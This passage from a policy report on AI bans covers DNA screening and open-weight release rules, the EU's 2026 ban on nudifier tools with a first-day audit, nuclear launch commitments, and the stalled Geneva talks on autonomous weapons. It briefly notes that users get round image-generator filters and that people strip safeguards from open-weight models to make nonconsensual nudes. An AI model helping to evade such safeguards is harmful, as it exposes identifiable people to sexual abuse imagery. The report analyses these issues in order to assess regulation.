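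In the United States, DNA screening has been largely voluntary. A 2024 federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not apply to privately funded customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites a 2026 open letter that calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Gounder still counted DNA screening among the gaps in September.

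In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen as part of its Biotech Act. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

Voluntary screening has the same weakness as a supplier's own AI ban. Careful companies pay for the screening, and a customer they turn away can look for a careless company. A law requiring screening would prevent this within a country, though customers could still order from abroad.

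### Whether to restrict the release of open-weight models

Since nobody can enforce a use ban on a downloaded model, some people want to restrict the release instead. They argue mainly that release is irreversible. A government that delays a harmless model by six months loses six months of benefits and can still change its mind, but it can't take back a released model that helps someone start an epidemic. This asymmetry justifies more caution about pathogens than about most other misuse, where one success does limited damage.

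Opponents of a general ban on model releases point out that the benefits are real and widespread. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants offline with a small model on their phones, and a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language. Mozilla argues that such groups could not have rented what they needed from a large company. It has long campaigned for open software, so it has chosen appealing examples, but a general ban would hurt people like these.

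Their models are also far less capable than frontier models. A small model that recognises cassava disease can't help anyone make a weapon, and a rule could easily exempt it by applying only to the most capable models. The argument for openness is harder to answer for large models that hospitals and universities run on their own computers to keep their data private.

The strongest objection to a national restriction is that it wouldn't work alone. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If the United States had forbidden its companies to release open-weight models, Ergo would not have come out on 1 December. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with a higher score, would still have been available, so the ban would not have hindered an attacker. It would, however, have deprived American universities that prefer not to depend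 on Chinese models of their best alternative.

An agreement between the United States and China would avoid this, but the two governments would have to trust each other, since either could train models in secret. It seems easier to defend a more modest rule that would require developers of the most capable open-weight models to filter dangerous biology out of the training data and let independent experts test the models before release. Unlike a ban on release, this rule would preserve nearly all of the models' uses. Moonshot filtered its model without an international agreement, so developers outside the United States may be willing to do at least the filtering.

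## The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people

The EU's ban on nudifiers, the websites and apps that turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude, took effect on 2 December 2026, and researchers published a first check the same day. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a weapons laboratory or a therapist is obeying a ban on using AI, but nudifiers are much easier to monitor because their operators need strangers to find them. Anyone with a browser can check whether a site still works, and traffic estimates show roughly how many people visit it.

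### From Grok to the Digital Omnibus

Nudifiers had been spreading for years by then. Some give away the first few pictures to anyone with an email address, and even children can use them, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). But Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, drew the most public attention to the problem. Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok in late December 2025, and within days people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real women and girls. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, estimated that Grok generated at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January alone, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026).

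A coalition of members of the European Parliament pushed for a ban. On 11 March, centre-right and centre-left members agreed to add one to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Parliament passed the package in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The member states approved it on 29 June (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026), and suppliers had until 2 December to adapt their products.

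The ban applied less than a year after the scandal, whereas the AI Act had taken more than three years to go from proposal to law. The rest of the package mostly eased the rules for companies, including by postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

### What the ban covers

The new wording, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), forbids AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The consent has to be for the fake itself, so a woman hasn't given it by posting a holiday photo or by having once posed nude for a photographer.

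The person depicted also has to be real and recognisable. The recitals, or explanatory notes, of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exclude cartoons, nudes of no identifiable person, and pictures that aren't sexually explicit and leave the intimate parts covered. Because of this last exclusion, the ban wouldn't have covered much of the scandal that led to it, since many of the pictures Grok made in January showed women in bikinis or underwear.

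A separate ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. It allows police investigations and compliance testing of AI systems if national law permits them.

A supplier breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to make the forbidden pictures. It also breaks the ban if its system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and produces such pictures as a foreseeable and repeatable result, without significant technical modification. The second rule is meant for general-purpose tools like Grok, which can undress people but aren't intended to. The table applies both rules to invented cases.

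| Case | Does the supplier break the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A website offers to undress anyone in an uploaded photo | Yes | The forbidden pictures are its purpose |
| A general image tool undresses real people on request and has no filter | Yes | The misuse is foreseeable and nothing prevents it |
| A general image tool has up-to-date filters, but a user finds a trick to get round them | Probably not, if the supplier fixes the weakness | The law asks for adequate safeguards, not perfect ones |
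| Someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and offers the result to others | Yes, the person who stripped them | The altered version counts as a new system |
| A tool dresses a real adult in a bikini | No | The intimate parts stay covered |

For general-purpose tools, the ban on a purpose thus works as a test of the product's design. An inspector can type in some requests and look at the results without knowing what any user intended. The supplier can block nude pictures of real people for everyone, so it doesn't have to guess why a customer wants one. In practice, the law makes suppliers add a capability restriction to the finished product. According to the recitals, this should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images.

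Suppliers can choose their safeguards. The recitals suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely.

Users break the ban only if they intend to make such a picture. According to Stanciuc, the ban covers anyone who uses an app for that purpose. But the AI Act generally exempts purely personal use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may be more likely to be prosecuted under criminal law than penalised under the AI Act.

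### The check on the first day

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation carried out the first check on the ban. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited nudifier websites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their total of more than 38 million.

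The researchers also tested ten sites by uploading a realistic AI-generated photo, so as not to undress a real person. None of the sites rejected the photo because of its content. Eight started undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result free of charge. (Grüne (2026), a press release from the Austrian Greens about the same research, puts the last number at five.)

Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). They had campaigned for the ban and want it strictly enforced, but anyone in Germany or Italy could check the main finding by trying to open the sites.

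The check mainly shows that the prospect of a large fine, which operators had known about for months, drove away at most one of the ten sites. It can't show how well the ban works once authorities enforce it, because no authority could have investigated and fined anybody by the first morning. As of 5 December, nobody appears to have published a newer check.

The upload test was limited because it used a photo of a person who didn't exist. The ban protects identifiable people, so a nude of that person wasn't illegal. In theory, a site could accept the test photo and still refuse a photo of a real person. That seems unlikely, since Mantzarlis found that the sites relied mainly on users to confirm that they had consent. He suggests letting regulators see fully how the sites process photos, or creating a legal safe harbour for tests with real photos that people have donated.

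The traffic figures are a useful baseline, but they don't measure the number of victims, because some visitors were only curious and others made dozens of pictures. The check also covered only websites, whereas the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* calls app stores "often the main way" people get to these tools.

### Why the sites stayed online

The one site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU. A single site is weak evidence, but this is what we would expect, because an Estonian company has an address in the EU where an authority can send an order and collect a fine. A fine of up to 7% of turnover doesn't deter an operator who is anonymous or in a distant country.

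The sites can also use consent as an excuse. Grüne reports that nine of the ten mention it only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick. The user uploading the photo ticks the box, and has an incentive to lie. According to the recitals, a supplier whose tool is meant for intimate pictures should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A ticked box almost certainly doesn't meet this standard, but an authority still has to open a case to establish that.

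Some countries have no authority ready to enforce the ban. Austria had not named one when the ban took effect, according to Grüne. In *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, Soares (2026) found in June that many national authorities lacked the legal powers they would need. Ireland's AI Office, which oversees many of the large technology companies because their European headquarters are there, was five months old. Germany was better prepared. Its regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act, according to Köver.

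National authorities, not the Commission's AI Office, are responsible for a small firm that builds a nudifier on another company's model, and any of these authorities can leave the case to another. People can complain to an authority or go straight to court, but the Commission's online complaint form only covers systems that the AI Office supervises. An Austrian woman who found a fake nude of herself could go to the police or hire a lawyer, but Austria had no AI authority to take her complaint.

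### The models behind the sites

At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If the label is accurate, Alibaba can't cut the sites off, because it doesn't control copies that other people run. An operator who loses one website can also put the same model behind a new one within days.

AI Forensics examined Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and Spaces, which are small apps that visitors can try in their browser. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual images of people who haven't consented. But AI Forensics found "virtually no safeguards" against uploading or running tools that make such images, according to The Next Web, and only 3% of the Spaces in its sample filtered the pictures they produced. Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, told *Wired* that most of the tested Spaces could make such images and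 that people were using them to do so.

The 3% figure shows that a rule in the terms of use achieves little if nobody builds it into the product. It doesn't mean that people abuse the other 97%, since an app without a filter can still attract only honest users. In late 2025, under pressure from Australia's online safety regulator, Hugging Face began requiring people who upload models to reduce the risk that others use them to make child abuse material, but that also left most of the work to the uploaders.

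Hugging Face could do much more than Alibaba because Spaces run on its website, where it can filter their results or take them down. As The Next Web argues, bans on nudifier apps don't cover the underlying models, which stay online when an app is closed. Spaces are a more serious gap than the models alone because, like a nudifier website, they have an upload button, which makes them easier to use.

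### Putting pressure on intermediaries

Even when an authority can't find a nudifier's operator, it can identify the companies the site depends on. According to Grüne, all ten sites used Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attacks. Eight let visitors log in with a Google account. At least five accepted payment through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. Mantzarlis also found ads on Meta's services for the platform behind one of the sites.

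These companies had about a year's warning. Indicator's earlier report, *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, counted five leading nudifiers that used Cloudflare and six out of ten that offered Google login. The two lists of sites may differ, so the higher later numbers don't prove that the problem grew, but it clearly persisted. X was also selling one popular nudifier a blue badge.

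Losing an intermediary would affect the sites in different ways:

- Without app stores, search results and advertising, fewer new customers would find them. People who already know the address could still visit.
- Without card payments, they would lose much of their income. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* describes how they sell monthly subscriptions and virtual coins. Some could switch to cryptocurrency, which fewer casual users have.
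- Without Google login, signing up would take a minute longer. This would probably deter very few people.
- Without Cloudflare, a site would be slower and easier to attack, but it could stay online with another provider.

On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission sent formal questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked how they had assessed the risk that nudifiers spread through their services and what they were doing to prevent it. It sent the questions under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that puts special duties on the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission has started with the services through which people find nudifiers. It did not send questions to Cloudflare or to the payment companies that nudifiers need to stay in business.

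A request for information is an early step and doesn't mean a company has broken the law. It can still work quickly, since Apple can remove an app in an afternoon without knowing who made it. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* describes how the organisation collects reports of such apps from the public and passes them to the platforms. But platforms have to keep removing the apps and their advertisements. Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 to stop it advertising nudifier apps on Facebook and Instagram, and about 18 months later the researchers still found advertisements from another operator.

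The clearest success for this approach involved a site for sharing deepfake pornography, rather than a tool that undresses people. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site of its kind, shut down permanently in May 2025 after a service provider stopped working with it, and no court had to identify the owner first.

### What earlier actions achieved

Authorities elsewhere have also acted against the operators of nudifiers without a special ban on AI. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudifier sites under existing laws, including those on unfair business practices. By the summer of 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer open to Californians. In Australia, the online safety regulator formally warned a British company whose nudifiers attracted about 100,000 Australian visits a month, and the company blocked Australian users in November 2025.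 The same month, the British regulator Ofcom fined the operator of another nudifier £50,000 for not having proper age checks.

All three had found somebody to sue, warn or fine. Their results suggest that operators give in when an authority knows who they are and threatens a real penalty. However, several sites only blocked visitors from the authority's jurisdiction, and visitors can usually get around such a block with a VPN, which makes their computer appear to be in another country.

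The total audience doesn't seem to have shrunk. San Francisco's 16 sites attracted about 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, or roughly 33 million a month, and the ten largest sites attracted more than 38 million in October 2026. The two counts may not be fully comparable, but new sites evidently replaced the ones that closed. San Francisco was acting alone, though, and couldn't give orders to app stores around the world. An EU authority that worked through intermediaries might do better, because new sites need payments and advertising as much as the old ones did.

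### The argument over safeguards

Critics can fairly say that the law doesn't specify how well suppliers' safeguards must work. The binding text requires them to "reliably prevent" the forbidden pictures, while under the recitals it is enough to "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood. The difference matters because even the best filters sometimes fail. OpenAI and Google block requests to undress people, but Köver notes that users can get round these blocks too. If "reliably" means almost always, hardly any image tool is legal, but if it means as well as the leading companies manage, the law requires only a weak industry standard.

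The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and will take comments until 8 January 2027, so suppliers have to obey the ban before they know how the Commission will interpret it. A large company can pay lawyers to guess, but a small developer might remove image editing altogether to avoid a penalty it might never have faced, and its honest users would lose the tool.

Liability for misuse worries developers of open-weight models most. According to Köver, AlgorithmWatch warned that making them liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large corporations. Legislators took some account of this by making anyone who strips out a model's safeguards responsible for the result. Under the recitals, what a supplier must do about later misuse also depends partly on how it released the system. This is fair to developers, but it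 leaves no one to fix the copies already in circulation.

A ban on apps whose sole function is to make nudes would have been clearer than the EU's rule but worse, because a supplier could escape it by adding a feature that changes the background. The British government announced a ban of its own in December 2025 and sped up the work in January, after the Grok scandal. IAPP's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science and technology committee, said the ban seemed to cover only single-purpose apps and doubted it would reach tools like Grok. To cover Grok, legislators needed some standard for safeguards, and a detailed list of required filters would have been out of date within a year.

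The vagueness also matters much less for the sites in the audit, because they advertise that they undress people and many let users pick sexual poses from a menu. An authority can act against them without deciding what counts as a state-of-the-art filter.

It is harder to say how much closing these sites would help. A ban is unlikely to stop a determined person from downloading an open-weight model and running it at home, but that takes a suitable computer and some patience. A 15-year-old who wants to humiliate a classmate is probably looking for a website that makes the image in a minute, and may give up or reconsider if the first few don't work. The tens of millions of visits to ten sites suggest that convenience matters a great deal, although nobody has measured how many visitors would look for another tool.

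Even a ban that many people evade could be worthwhile, because it blocks so little of value. People can still make nudes of themselves or of consenting adults, and the recitals protect medical uses. If the ten sites closed to Europeans and, hypothetically, 70% of the visits moved elsewhere, the EU would still have about 1.9 million fewer visits a month. Filters on general-purpose tools, however, will sometimes block legitimate images, such as those for a breast cancer leaflet or a life-drawing class.

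Repeating the October count next spring would show whether visits from the EU had fallen, as long as it covered the largest sites at that time as well as the original ten.

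## Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons: bans between states

Armies keep their weapons software secret, whereas nudifier websites have to be easy to find, and no authority can fine a state for what its weapons software does. A ban between states therefore depends largely on whether governments want to comply. Several nuclear powers have accepted a narrow ban, under which people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. States have discussed a much broader ban, on weapons that choose their own targets, in Geneva since 2014, but in November 2026 they could not agree to negotiate it.

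### Human control of nuclear weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The same year, it made a similar commitment jointly with Britain and France. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

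A month later, Congress put a related policy into the annual defence act. Under this policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision. The act sets no penalty for ignoring the policy.

These commitments differ in how much they cover. The one by the United States, Britain and France includes the information a leader relies on. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Congress was mainly concerned with what happens after that decision. None of the commitments is a treaty, and Russia appears to have made no comparable pledge. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, but the United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

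Even so, this is an easy ban to accept. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so few governments have to agree, and all of them would suffer from a war that started by mistake. They also give up very little, because a country with missiles hidden on submarines can still retaliate after an attack and gains almost nothing by letting a machine launch in seconds. The Soviet Union did build a partly automatic system, Perimeter, so it could strike back if an attack killed its leaders, but as far as outsiders know, the launch was still up to officers in a bunker.

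The Biden–Xi statement leaves open how much a human decision to launch can rely on AI. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If an AI had first checked the satellite data and put the probability of an attack at 99%, Petrov would still have made the judgement, but under much more pressure to accept the warning. A president who then ordered a launch based on such a warning would still have complied with the wording of the statement.

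Armed forces have a good reason to use AI in early warning, since faster analysis could give a leader more minutes to think. Banning all such uses might make accidental war more likely. But a commitment that covers only the final launch decision does not ensure that the warning is right or that the options an AI recommends include waiting.

No government will let a rival examine its launch software, so China and the United States cannot check whether humans still control each other's nuclear launch decisions. They have to take each other's word. This is tolerable because a state that secretly handed the decision to AI would endanger itself too.

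### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States disagree about what a ban on autonomous weapons would cover. The Geneva expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The Pentagon similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

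China proposed a far narrower definition in a 2018 paper, which listed five features: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China can support a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons without giving up much that it might build.

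Most supporters of a treaty favour a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ban would cover those whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes also banning those designed or used to target people directly, and allowing the others to target only "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a farmhouse becomes one only if soldiers use it, which is much harder for software to judge.

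Supporters also want "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners introduced in 2013. It roughly means that a person knows enough about a particular attack, and has enough power over it, to be responsible for the result. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander might exercise hours before an attack, when choosing where to send a weapon. The draft combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and delegates spent part of their September 2025 session debating what that phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

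### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose an operator sends an armed drone towards a truck, and the enemy jams the radio link when the drone is three kilometres away. The table lists five ways the manufacturer could have programmed the drone to respond. The last column assumes a two-tier treaty that follows the ICRC's proposals.

| What the drone does next | Does it select its own target? | Result under the treaty |
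|---|---|---|
| Flies home | No | Allowed |
| Hits the truck, which the operator had already marked | No | Outside the definition |
| Looks for tanks for ten minutes in a small area without civilians | Yes | Allowed, within limits |
| Looks for anyone carrying a rifle | Yes | Banned, because it targets people |
| Looks for any vehicle, anywhere, until its battery runs out | Yes | Banned, because nobody can foresee what it will hit |

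States would argue most about the tank-hunting drone. The operator has chosen the kind of target, the area and the time, so a supporter of the American wording could say that a person has exercised judgement. But if a tank's crew climbs out to surrender, the operator can't see them and can't call off the drone. Someone who wants a person to approve each strike would say that nobody controls this attack. China's definition would exclude all five drones because none of them learns.

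Turkey drew attention to this ambiguity in September 2026. According to a UN transcript, it accepted the expert group's text on the understanding that the text doesn't rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". It gave self-protection and navigation as examples, but a government could make the same argument for a drone that hunts tanks after its operator has approved the search. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis of the agreed definition, questions in its subtitle whether states reached consensus without agreeing.

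The definition also leaves out AI that only recommends targets. The US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day of its war with Iran, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by InternetUA. If a person orders each strike, the system does not count as an autonomous weapon, however briefly that person looks at the recommendation. A requirement for people to review targets that AI selects would have addressed this. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia had that requirement removed from the September text. They also had requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably deleted. The final session lasted about 15 hours, and smaller delegations, which had fewer lawyers, could not keep up with the changes.

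### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular kinds of weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to start negotiating "an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so its judgements are partisan, but its account of the talks is unusually detailed.

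An "instrument" need not be binding, which may explain why fewer states supported a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that more than 100 states wanted new law. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a treaty or were open to negotiating one.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee suggested a slower timetable, ending in 2028.

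The conference opened on 16 November with a procedural dispute. Russia refused to approve the agenda because it wanted to restrict when observers could speak. Its main objection was to the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* reports that the United States also disliked Russia's conditions, so the two opponents of a treaty weren't acting together on everything.

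When delegates reached the substance, supporters gave up one element after another. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the last night:

- On Friday afternoon, the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol", though few delegates seemed to know what that was.
- Later it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
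- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, it was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia had reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November.

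The mandate that states adopted tells the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, states will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The UN's disarmament chief also welcomed it, though she conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts can now work on a text instead of only listing what one might contain, but Russia and the United States can each still block it in 2028.

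Military powers took different positions. Israel joined the United States and Russia in resisting a timetable for binding rules, and Britain did not back a joint call by 50 states for negotiations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). China and Ukraine were not among the five states that voted no in October. China defines autonomous weapons narrowly, which makes it easier for it to be accommodating. Ukraine has more to lose from strict rules, because Russian jamming regularly cuts the links to its drones and it has developed drones that can finish an attack without a link.

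### Why the opponents don't want a treaty

The United States argues that international humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war, already covers autonomous weapons. The law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and not to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, whatever weapon they use. The United States therefore prefers voluntary guidelines, and Russia, India and Turkey support this position, as Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. In the summer, the United States formally approached at least six governments about the draft.

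Russia likewise says that existing law is enough. In a 2024 working paper, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and it regards consensus as the way to protect those interests. On this view, a large majority's support for a rule does not justify binding the countries that would have to fight under it.

The United States and Israel have also argued that autonomy can save civilians. A missile that recognises its target could abort when a bus drives into view, while an exhausted soldier might fire anyway. This is a serious argument against banning every autonomous weapon, and the two-tier proposal partly accommodates it by allowing some of them. The argument doesn't apply to weapons that are too unreliable to recognise the bus. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in autonomous weapons because of concern about this kind of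 unreliability.

The argument that existing law is enough is convincing for the worst cases, since a commander who releases a drone that attacks any vehicle it meets is probably breaking the law already. But the law doesn't specify how much a commander has to know about a target that software will pick ten minutes later, or how long the software may search for one. Two armies could answer such questions differently and each sincerely claim to obey the law. Supporters want a treaty mainly to settle these questions.

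Opponents could fairly reply that nobody yet knows the right limits and that a protocol is slow to amend. Those are reasons to write limits that states can review every few years, but they are weak reasons to remove a requirement that weapons work predictably.

### Checking a weapon whose autonomy is software

Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow worked partly because missiles and silos are large. Each side could count them by satellite and send inspectors. An inspector who examines an armed drone finds a camera, a processor, a radio and an explosive. These parts may not show which of the five drones in the table it is, because all five could be physically identical and differ only in one setting.

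A country could show inspectors a drone that flies home when it loses contact, then load the tank-hunting software after they leave. The update might take a minute by cable. Even honest governments would be reluctant to show inspectors the code, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognises tanks could paint its tanks to fool the drone.

Observers can't tell whether the drone is an autonomous weapon by watching it in battle either. If it hits a truck despite heavy jamming, it was probably steering itself. But it is an autonomous weapon only if its software chose the truck, and an observer can't tell whether the software did so or the operator had marked the truck beforehand.

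States could require each weapon to keep a tamper-resistant record of what its operator saw and ordered, which would give investigators some evidence after a suspicious attack. But the weapon's owner would hold most of these records and could get rid of incriminating ones, and many drones destroy their memory when they explode. An enemy that recovers an unexploded drone has the skill and motive to examine its software, but outsiders would have reason to doubt the findings it published.

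A treaty could also restrict features that are easier to inspect, such as by forbidding armed drones that have no hardware for receiving human commands. An inspector could check for this by opening the drone. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would be somewhat easier to monitor than a general duty of human control. A weapon built to attack people may need a different warhead and different training images from one built to attack tanks, although many small drones can attack either.

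In practice, each state would mostly inspect itself. International law already obliges many states to review new weapons before they use them, and they usually keep the results secret. When Turkey accepted the September text, it insisted that each state conduct these reviews according to its own obligations. Such reviews can prevent careless mistakes in an army that wants to obey, and they give a military lawyer grounds to object, but they do not reassure a neighbour that suspects cheating.

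### Blinding lasers and landmines

Weapons bans don't always need inspectors. In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China have all joined it. The protocol has no inspection system, yet no army is known to have adopted such lasers as a standard weapon.

Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. They already had better ways to stop a soldier, and the protocol lets them keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if those sometimes blind someone by accident. The definition of a banned laser is also simple, because it depends on what the maker designed the laser to do to a human eye. A breach would be hard to hide, since it would leave blinded soldiers in hospitals.

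Under both the nuclear commitment and the laser ban, governments give up something they hardly want. A ban on autonomous weapons would be different, at least now. If states had banned them in 2014, when few existed, they would have given up a possible future advantage. Now jamming on the battlefield gives every army a strong reason to want drones that work without a radio link. The laser ban shows only that the CCW can ban a weapon by consensus when the major powers don't object.

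Landmines are the closer comparison, both because a mine is a crude autonomous weapon that attacks whoever steps on it and because of how the ban on them came about. The CCW's parties failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996. Canada and other governments then negotiated one outside the CCW, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

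Members of the mine ban have nevertheless destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost stopped. Recorded deaths and injuries fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, although mine clearance and the end of several wars also contributed. The numbers have since risen again with the wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine.

The treaty was workable because a mine is a physical object that anyone can identify. Members can count their stocks and burn them in front of witnesses, and a mine in the ground is evidence of a breach. A state that has destroyed a million mines needs time and money to replace them, whereas it can restore deleted targeting software from a backup.

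The mine ban also shows that states may leave a treaty when the military value of the banned weapon rises. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left since late 2025 because they fear a Russian invasion. These law-abiding democracies had accepted the ban for years, and they left through the treaty's own procedure. If they were unwilling to give up mines under the threat of invasion, they are unlikely to give up autonomous drones.

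### A treaty without the main military powers

After Geneva, supporters may try the route the mine campaigners took. Before the conference, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross had already urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW, modelled on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The UN General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

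Such a treaty could have clear definitions and real prohibitions, because no state could veto them. It would bind its members' armed forces and could forbid their companies to make or export the banned weapons. The export ban could matter in smaller wars, where governments and militias buy most of their weapons abroad. The treaty might also make some buyers outside it more cautious, as the mine ban did.

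But the treaty would not bind the United States, Russia, Israel or any other producer that stayed out. A buyer refused by a Brazilian company could turn to one of them. Someone could also build a crude autonomous drone from a commercial airframe and open-source image recognition software, which was never possible with a nuclear missile. The treaty would have the most effect on countries that neither make such weapons nor expect to face them soon.

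NATO members that joined the treaty would also have to work with allies that had not. A Belgian officer bound by the treaty might serve in a joint headquarters that uses American drones to select targets, and would need to know which orders were legal. The members of the cluster munitions treaty solved this by allowing joint operations with non-members, which kept the alliance working but left those allies free to use the banned weapon.

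The supporters can take part in the expert group until 2028 while preparing a separate treaty in case it fails. A credible alternative might make the CCW talks more productive, since the United States and Russia would lose their influence over the wording if the others negotiated elsewhere. But each year the supporters wait, more armies train with these drones and more companies depend on selling them. If the supporters do write their own treaty, a ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people would be a better core than a general demand for human control, because even those who support that demand might have to argue after every strike about what it means.

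## Where banned activity goes: Italy, US police forces and Chinese bitcoin mining

An arms buyer who can't get an autonomous drone from a country bound by a treaty may get one from a country outside it. Other bans have had similar results. A therapy app left Illinois but ChatGPT stayed, and the Pentagon replaced Claude with rival models. Some of the 76 experts feared such displacement, but nobody has measured how much a ban on high-stakes AI causes. There are better data on Italy's block of ChatGPT, American cities' bans on face recognition by their own police, and China's ban on bitcoin mining.

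Displacement can take four forms. Suppose a city forbids landlords to use AI to choose tenants. A landlord who wants to carry on could:

- use a hidden route, by running the same software on a private laptop
- get another user to do it, by asking a letting agent in the next town to run the search and phone back with a name
- go to another place, by selling up and buying flats in a city without the ban
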